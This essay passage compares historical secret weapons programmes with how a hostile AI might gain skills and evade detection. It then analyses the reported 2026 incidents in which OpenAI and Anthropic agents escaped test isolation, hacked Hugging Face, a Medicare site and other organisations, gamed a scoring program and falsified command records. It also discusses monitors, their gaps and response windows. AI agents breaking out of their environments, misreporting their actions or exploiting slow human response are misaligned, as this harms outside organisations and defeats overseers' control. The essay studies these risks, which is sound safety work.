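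Outsiders learned about these programmes from construction, purchases, defeat in war and people who talked, not from seeing a trial fail. Enrichment machines break inside buildings, where only the staff hear them. South Africa had prepared a nuclear test site but had not yet carried out a test. This weakens the claim that failures would expose an AI, but also means an AI could be exposed without a visible failure.

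Analysts can also look for the wrong thing. Iraq relied heavily on an enrichment method from the 1940s that Western experts considered obsolete. The Wilson Center describes a declassified study in which the CIA saw "no hard evidence" that Iraq was set on acquiring nuclear weapons. Hansen (2011), in *Intelligence and Nuclear Proliferation*, lists Iraq in 1991 among several cases that surprised observers.

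Al Majalla's *How Israel deceived the US and built the bomb* reports that when American scientists visited Dimona in May 1961, the director told them the reactor would give Israel experience for a future nuclear power industry. The visitors saw real equipment and real learning, but the stated purpose was false. An AI practising through ordinary work could give a similar explanation, and its employer would have even less reason to doubt it.

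Watching one person closely may reveal little about a whole programme. According to Good Authority, British and American intelligence were watching Abdul Qadeer Khan when he began buying nuclear equipment abroad for Pakistan, yet both countries underestimated Pakistan's progress. Khan later sold equipment to Libya, and intelligence about his network helped expose the Libyan programme. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Pentagon study finds agencies ill-equipped to detect emerging nuclear nations* quotes a former senior official who thought that public information always contained evidence of secret nuclear work but that no part of the American government put it together.

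But legitimate work can also make a secret programme easier to find. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2022) argues that a country with nuclear power stations is better able to build a bomb, but is also more likely to have a parallel weapons programme detected and has more to lose from sanctions. Miller attributes these effects largely to policies adopted by people who had worried since the start of the nuclear age that power stations would lead to bombs. If companies and governments worried in advance about what AI systems could learn at work, they could likewise arrange inspections. Without inspections, ordinary work would remain good cover for an AI acquiring practical knowledge.

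### Failures that everyone saw

North Korea's long-range rockets are the clearest case of failures that outsiders both noticed and understood. The country launched them in 1998, 2006, 2009 and April 2012, and all four launches failed. It claimed that two had put satellites into orbit, but nobody else could find the satellites. Foreign journalists were in the country for the April 2012 launch, and state media admitted that it had failed. The next launch, that December, put a satellite into orbit.

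In 2016, most tests of another missile, the Musudan, failed. The following year, North Korea successfully tested different missiles that appeared able to reach the United States. In 2023 it tried three times to launch a spy satellite and succeeded on the third attempt. After each failure, state media announced what had gone wrong and said there would be another launch.

North Korea agreed in 1999 to suspend long-range missile tests while it held talks with the United States, and did not resume them until 2006. The United Nations Security Council then imposed a series of sanctions. The pause in testing probably delayed the programme by years, but neither the talks nor the sanctions ended it.

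Governments knew what the launches meant but were unwilling to risk the consequences of stopping them by force. North Korea could shell Seoul, China did not want the regime to collapse, and by late 2006 North Korea had tested a nuclear bomb. Aum had no comparable way to deter the police once they decided to act, and an AI confined to a few computers might also lack one. An AI that ran hospitals, banks and power grids would be more like North Korea, because people might hesitate to shut it down even after recognising the threat.

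Outsiders who watch a country's weapons tests cannot always tell what it has learned. North Korea carried out six underground nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, but Open Nuclear Network's *DPRK Comparison to Historical and Current Nuclear Programmes* (2026) still treats whether the country has mastered boosting, a way of getting a bigger explosion from the same amount of nuclear material, as a critical unknown. People watching an AI's experiments might likewise know that it was making progress without knowing how close it was to a usable weapon.

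### How much delay practice caused

The need for practical knowledge clearly slowed some of these programmes, but its effect is hard to separate from other causes of delay. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that designing nuclear weapons depends on judgement gained from experience and from working with other designers. They suggest that if everyone stopped this work for long enough, the skill could die out, and a later generation would have to reinvent part of it despite having the documents.

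The countries that followed the United States provide some evidence that written knowledge was not enough to build a bomb quickly. The Soviet Union had detailed information from its spies, and Britain had scientists who had worked on the American bomb. Yet the Soviet Union took four years from the summer of 1945, and Britain took nearly six from its government's decision in January 1947, while the Manhattan Project had taken about three.

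These differences show only that having a description of a working bomb did not let either country build one quickly. They do not show how much time learning by doing took. Both countries had to build reactors and produce plutonium, which takes a long time even for people who know exactly how, and both were recovering from the war. They also avoided some American mistakes.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley reaches a similar conclusion about biological weapons in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). In one of her cases, a Soviet facility needed about five years to reproduce a weapon that other Soviet scientists had already developed, even though it had their documents and help from experienced staff. She attributes much of the difficulty in such programmes to poor management and secrecy, which kept specialists from sharing what they knew.

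Aum had both problems. Its chief biologist had trained with viruses, not bacteria, and Global Security Newswire quotes Danzig saying that working with bacteria takes "a hands-on feel". Bleek agrees that tacit knowledge mattered, but thinks bungling contributed as much to the cult's failures as the difficulty of the task. The cult's leaders also exaggerated their progress to please Asahara, so he could not learn properly from their failures. An AI that recorded its results honestly could avoid that kind of delay, but it would still have to acquire the practical skill or find people who had it.

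### How far the comparison with AI goes

Historians mostly study programmes that somebody discovered. Suppose every secret programme lasts ten years and has a 10% chance of being discovered each year. About 35% would never come to light, and the rest would be discovered after 4.6 years on average. If the programmes instead continued until someone found them, the average would be ten years. A historian who knew only about the discovered programmes would think discovery was much quicker and more certain than it was. South Africa reduced this bias a little by announcing in 1993 that it had built six bombs and dismantled them. Groups that failed, gave up and told nobody are missing from the record.

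An AI might also leave people less time to respond. Almost nine months passed between the attacks in Matsumoto and Tokyo, and even that was too short for the police to prevent the second attack. If an AI needed only a tenth as long between a rehearsal and its main attempt, people would have 27 days, about as long as the public had between the test in New Mexico and the bombing of Hiroshima. The AI could not always go that fast, because equipment and materials take time to arrive. North Korea, for example, could not have launched its rockets every few days, however quickly its engineers thought.

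Having many copies would help an AI in other ways. About a dozen of Asahara's closest followers personally carried out the cult's attacks while running its departments, so arresting a few people could disrupt both. Copies of an AI could divide the work, replace any copy that people shut down, and pool their results without the rivalry that misled Asahara. But if people discovered what one copy was doing, they would have reason to suspect all the others, as Sokolsky expects in *Contra EY*.

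The human programmes also depended on helpers, and so would an AI that could not yet build and operate its own machines. Bleek thinks that the ordinary members of Aum who staffed its weapons facilities often did not know what the facilities were for, which makes it more plausible that an AI could use unwitting workers, as Yudkowsky imagines. But people who do know can talk, as Fuchs did, and even those who don't may mention a strange order or a bad smell to someone who understands what it means. Replacing the helpers with robots would remove this risk, but the AI would need to acquire the robots first.

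## How quickly people noticed and responded to the AI incidents of 2026

Whether people can stop an attack in time, as the Japanese police failed to do in Tokyo, depends on how long the attacker still needs and on how quickly people react. Suppose that a hostile AI still needs time N when the first visible sign of its plan appears. People then have to notice the sign, attribute it (establish who or what caused it), decide what to do, and do it. The window for intervention is the time left over:

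W = N − (time to notice + time to attribute + time to decide + time to act)

If people take 12 weeks to notice and attribute the sign and another 4 weeks to decide and act, their response takes 16 weeks. That is 10 weeks before an AI that still needs 26 weeks would finish, but a week after one that needs only 15.

N can also change during an investigation. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a "control lag", in which developers change their systems faster than anyone can assess the changes and respond. If a company introduces a more capable model every eight weeks but takes 12 weeks to investigate an incident, a newer model will be running before the investigation ends, and it might need less time than the old one. Sienicki and Sienicki note that a lag is not always dangerous, because existing restrictions may already cover the new model and the company can postpone using it.

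In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers. These incidents can be used to study how quickly people notice and respond when AI systems do things their developers did not intend, because the companies published many of the dates. None of the incidents was an attempt at takeover.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI tested how well its models could hack. It launched tens of thousands of agents, AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves. OpenAI meant to keep them off the internet and isolated from one another. Between 11 and 13 July, some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets.

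METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what the agents did. METR, which evaluates advanced AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Some of the test's tasks were impossible, and agents with those tasks often looked for a way to cheat. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and divided up the work. About 700 of them joined the attack.

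The agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, writes that the agents had a method of cheating on any task within four hours. They did not use it because they assumed that the scoring program would check how they had got their answers. They attacked another company to get around this check, which, as far as METR knows, OpenAI had not included.

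The agents gained administrator access to parts of Hugging Face's systems and copied passwords, private code and some private data. They spread from one machine to several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company found no tampering with its public models and datasets. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents also hacked four other services.

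The break-in had a long prehistory, which OpenAI set out in a technical report in August:

| Date | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run left a message asking other agents for a missing file | |
| 26 May | Agents got onto the internet without permission | At about this time, an internal team saw some of the messages and internet use |
| 26–27 June | Agents taking the hacking test gained administrator access to a shared OpenAI service | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to the test and advised that it did not have to stop |
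| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashed the service | Staff discovered the administrator access, took the service offline and blocked the routes they had found |
| 7 July | | OpenAI resumed the hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board | |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion that it had detected earlier that week |
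| 19–20 July | Agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems | A new alert led OpenAI to discover that its agents had attacked Hugging Face |
| 25 July | | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible |
| 29 July | | OpenAI shut down one more version from the same family of models, which it had missed |

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in to attribute it to its own agents, and another five days to stop using the main model. The attribution came 55 days after agents first got onto the internet, on 26 May.

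Inadequate responses were a bigger problem than failures to notice. On 27 June, 14 days before the break-in, OpenAI staff investigated an alert and correctly identified the test causing it, but let the test continue. On 5 July they treated the agents' administrator access as a software vulnerability, fixed it and restarted the tests two days later. OpenAI says its incident-response leaders did not yet know about the message board or understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others.

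The fix lasted about a day after the tests resumed. OpenAI notes that the agents who set up the new message board came from a model it had trained while the old message board and internet access were available. The model may therefore have learned in training that such routes were worth looking for. During the test, agents also learned from one another's trials. METR found that some risked failing their own task by running experiments to get information for the group, and that the group reached milestones no single agent could have reached. The agents learned by doing within a few days, and their failures were hard to pick out among tens of thousands of test runs in which agents were supposed to be hacking something.

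### Two companies with half the evidence each

Hugging Face noticed the attack within days, using AI to sort through its security alerts. It could tell that AI agents were responsible, but not which model they ran on or who had launched them.

The day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the intruder had taken any of OpenAI's data. Two days later, agents set off the alert inside OpenAI. OpenAI says this activity was unrelated to Hugging Face, but while investigating it, staff found Hugging Face passwords in some saved files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because of the attack, and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI learned it was responsible.

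Attribution depended partly on luck. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone after 13 July, the company might have taken much longer to find the passwords. The agents had also made little effort to hide their identity from Hugging Face, because they were trying to fool a scoring program.

The agents tried to hide things from the scoring program, and their methods would have been useful against human investigators. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, an agent made the record show a different command from the one it ran. All the cases METR saw were small. An AI that could do this throughout its records would make attribution much slower.

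AI helped the defenders too. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and says this took hours instead of days. Its first attempt failed because the commercial models it tried refused to process the attacker's commands. The models' safeguards could not distinguish a company investigating an attack from someone planning one. Hugging Face then switched to a freely available model it could run on its own computers.

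Nearly all the dates for events inside OpenAI come from the company. METR and Redwood spent six days at its offices studying how the agents behaved, mostly between 7 and 13 July, and did not examine how OpenAI investigated or responded. They had to rely on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read most of the transcripts. OpenAI had an interest in making its response look good, but the report is more believable because it includes several embarrassing details, such as the decision of 27 June.

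### Eighty-four days to tell the Australian government

On 18 June, another OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines when a statistics website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, blocked its access to some information. The agent got around the block and opened non-public files. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes OpenAI as saying that the agent had seen aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that a review had found no evidence of access to patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

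OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because the Hugging Face attack had led it to review its agents' activity. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) cites documents tabled in November that show OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, 55 days after it happened. OpenAI then took another 29 days to tell the government.

OpenAI emailed the agency at a public address on 10 September. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that staff checked this inbox once a day and that it received many hoaxes. They saw the email the next day, but their department took four more days to report it to the national cybersecurity centre, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. By then the total delay was about three months, and the government was responsible for the smallest part of it.

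Some of OpenAI's delay may have been deliberate. Its framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, published on 16 September, puts cases that affect other organisations on a "Slow Track" for security reasons. Publishing details of a weakness before its owner has fixed it can help other attackers, which is a good reason not to tell the public but doesn't justify waiting 29 days to tell the owner.

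The Medicare case was not isolated. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by 23 October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that three Anthropic models broke into three real organisations during tests that Anthropic had set up incorrectly. One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. The earliest incident happened in April, and Anthropic disclosed all three on 30 July, so the earliest took at least three months to become public. Anthropic's disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's, which suggests that OpenAI's disclosure may have led Anthropic to check its own records. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth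 incident.

### How much time these delays would leave

The table below applies the formula to the 2026 delays instead of invented ones. The 14 days run from the start of the Hugging Face break-in until OpenAI stopped using the main model, and the 84 days run from the Medicare incident until OpenAI's email. The 84 days don't include any time for the government to act. The last column uses a target that OpenAI has since set for itself.

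| Time the AI still needs | Left after 84 days | Left after 14 days | Left after 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 weeks, for the fastest batch of computer chips | 14 days | 84 days | Nearly 14 weeks |
| 6 weeks, for one slow round of protein experiments | None | 28 days | Nearly 6 weeks |
| 13 hours, for a break-in like the one at Hugging Face | None | None | 12 hours |

Even responding as slowly as they did in 2026, people would have had time to stop an AI that still had to develop new hardware, provided that they counted from the right event and then acted. An AI that had only computer work left would have finished long before anyone identified it. The critics' argument that a takeover would be slow and visible is therefore much better supported for an AI that needs factories than for one that only needs to hack.

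OpenAI uses monitoring programs to check what its models do and the reasoning they write out while working. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting something worrying. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. OpenAI says its present monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

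That claim is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly, but OpenAI made the claim after it knew what to look for. The target also counts from the moment a monitor picks something up, so it doesn't help with anything the monitors miss. If most alerts are false alarms, meeting the target will mean repeatedly pausing valuable work needlessly. Staff may then start to give unclear cases the benefit of the doubt, as they did on 27 June.

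Outside reviewers have also found gaps. On 22 October, METR and Redwood reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this, according to The Straits Times.

### Pauses that lasted weeks

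Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that after the July break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In this stage of training, a model improves by trial and error. Smaller training runs soon resumed, while the largest stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI wrote in August that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company had also begun to rewrite its main safety rules.

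These measures delayed OpenAI's products only briefly. On 3 September, 45 days after learning that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI began releasing a more capable model, GPT-6 Astra. Some of the agents that broke into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July ran on a model from the same family, though OpenAI had trained that model differently in the later stages.

In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. The pause therefore began on about 20 September, which is also the date the Press Trust of India gives for the incident. If both dates are right, OpenAI stopped training within about a day of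 the model gaining access. In June, it had seen agents do something at least as serious and had let them continue. The change in response is the best evidence that the Hugging Face attack changed how people at OpenAI behaved.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its defences. The agents used previously unknown software flaws to escape their restricted environments, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws. It says it found no way of getting online that agents "could trivially exploit" without its monitors noticing, which doesn't rule out routes that take more effort. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which announced all this on 23 October, also describes moving training and testing to offline environments.

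OpenAI gave up a public release planned for October when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, although no law required it to hold the model back. According to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026), the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

Some company leaders asked for a wider slowdown. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for AI companies to admit outside evaluators, for the industry to coordinate on the pace of progress, and for countries to cooperate. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the whole industry did not need to slow down.

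The American government did not impose a slowdown either. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for each company. NDTV Profit reported that the accord was voluntary and unenforceable in court. That week, according to the Associated Press, Trump promised never to "stifle" AI. Australia set up a taskforce to review how its government handles AI incidents, and plans to use the findings to draft laws on AI standards.

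### Whether warnings lead to action

Long before 2026, people who worried about AI disagreed about what a warning would achieve. Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that no event would make everyone agree that it was time to act. He cited a 1968 psychology experiment in which smoke began to fill a room while students completed a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored it did so only 10% of the time. In his view, people look at one another to judge whether they are in danger, and when everyone is trying to look calm, everyone concludes that nothing is wrong. He thought a fire alarm was useful because it lets people leave without looking foolish, and he expected AI to produce many warning signs but nothing that would serve the same purpose.

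Nate Soares made a related argument about governments in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022). He pointed out that COVID-19 had shown how much harm a pandemic could do, yet governments had not banned research that makes viruses more dangerous. If the pandemic did not lead to such an obvious precaution, he saw little reason to expect a smaller AI disaster to lead to one that is much harder to take.

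Sokolsky expected that a public failure would turn people against every machine that could run a dangerous AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expected that the owners of a misbehaving robot would immediately shut it down and redesign it.

The events at OpenAI before July fit Yudkowsky's account well. An internal team saw agents on the internet in May, other staff investigated in June, and nobody stopped the tests, even though they already had enough information to do so. The attack on Hugging Face worked a little like an alarm. After it, the heads of two rival companies could say publicly that the industry should slow down, and OpenAI's staff had permission to halt expensive work because of an unexplained alert. Trump and Zuckerberg were apparently not persuaded. But Yudkowsky mainly predicted that people would not agree on how close AGI was, and a break-in at one company is only indirect evidence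 about that.

Soares's prediction has been right so far about the American government, whose main response was a voluntary accord. It has been less accurate about the companies. OpenAI changed its monitoring, stopped training in September and held back a finished model, all within about ten weeks. But these incidents are a weak test of his prediction. They killed nobody, governments usually take longer than a few months to pass laws, and a weak response to minor harm doesn't show how they would respond to a serious attack.

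The events of 2026 did not fit Sokolsky's prediction well. AI agents attacked several companies and a government website, the attacks became public within weeks or months, and OpenAI was training its most capable models again by October. Sokolsky had in mind a recognisably hostile failure, which might provoke a much stronger reaction. Still, an AI deciding whether to risk a visible trial would have learned from 2026 that a failure that looks like an accident may set its developer's work back by a few weeks.

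Narayanan and Kapoor were closer to the truth. OpenAI shut down the model that led the attack and locked away its files, though only two weeks after the attack began and two months after the first signs. What the model had learned may have outlasted it. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found material that earlier agents had left in a shared store, and used it to regain administrator access without repeating the work. OpenAI also plans to train future models not to behave in these ways. If that training removes only the behaviour that OpenAI's monitors can see, people will see fewer warning signs, but later models will be no safer.
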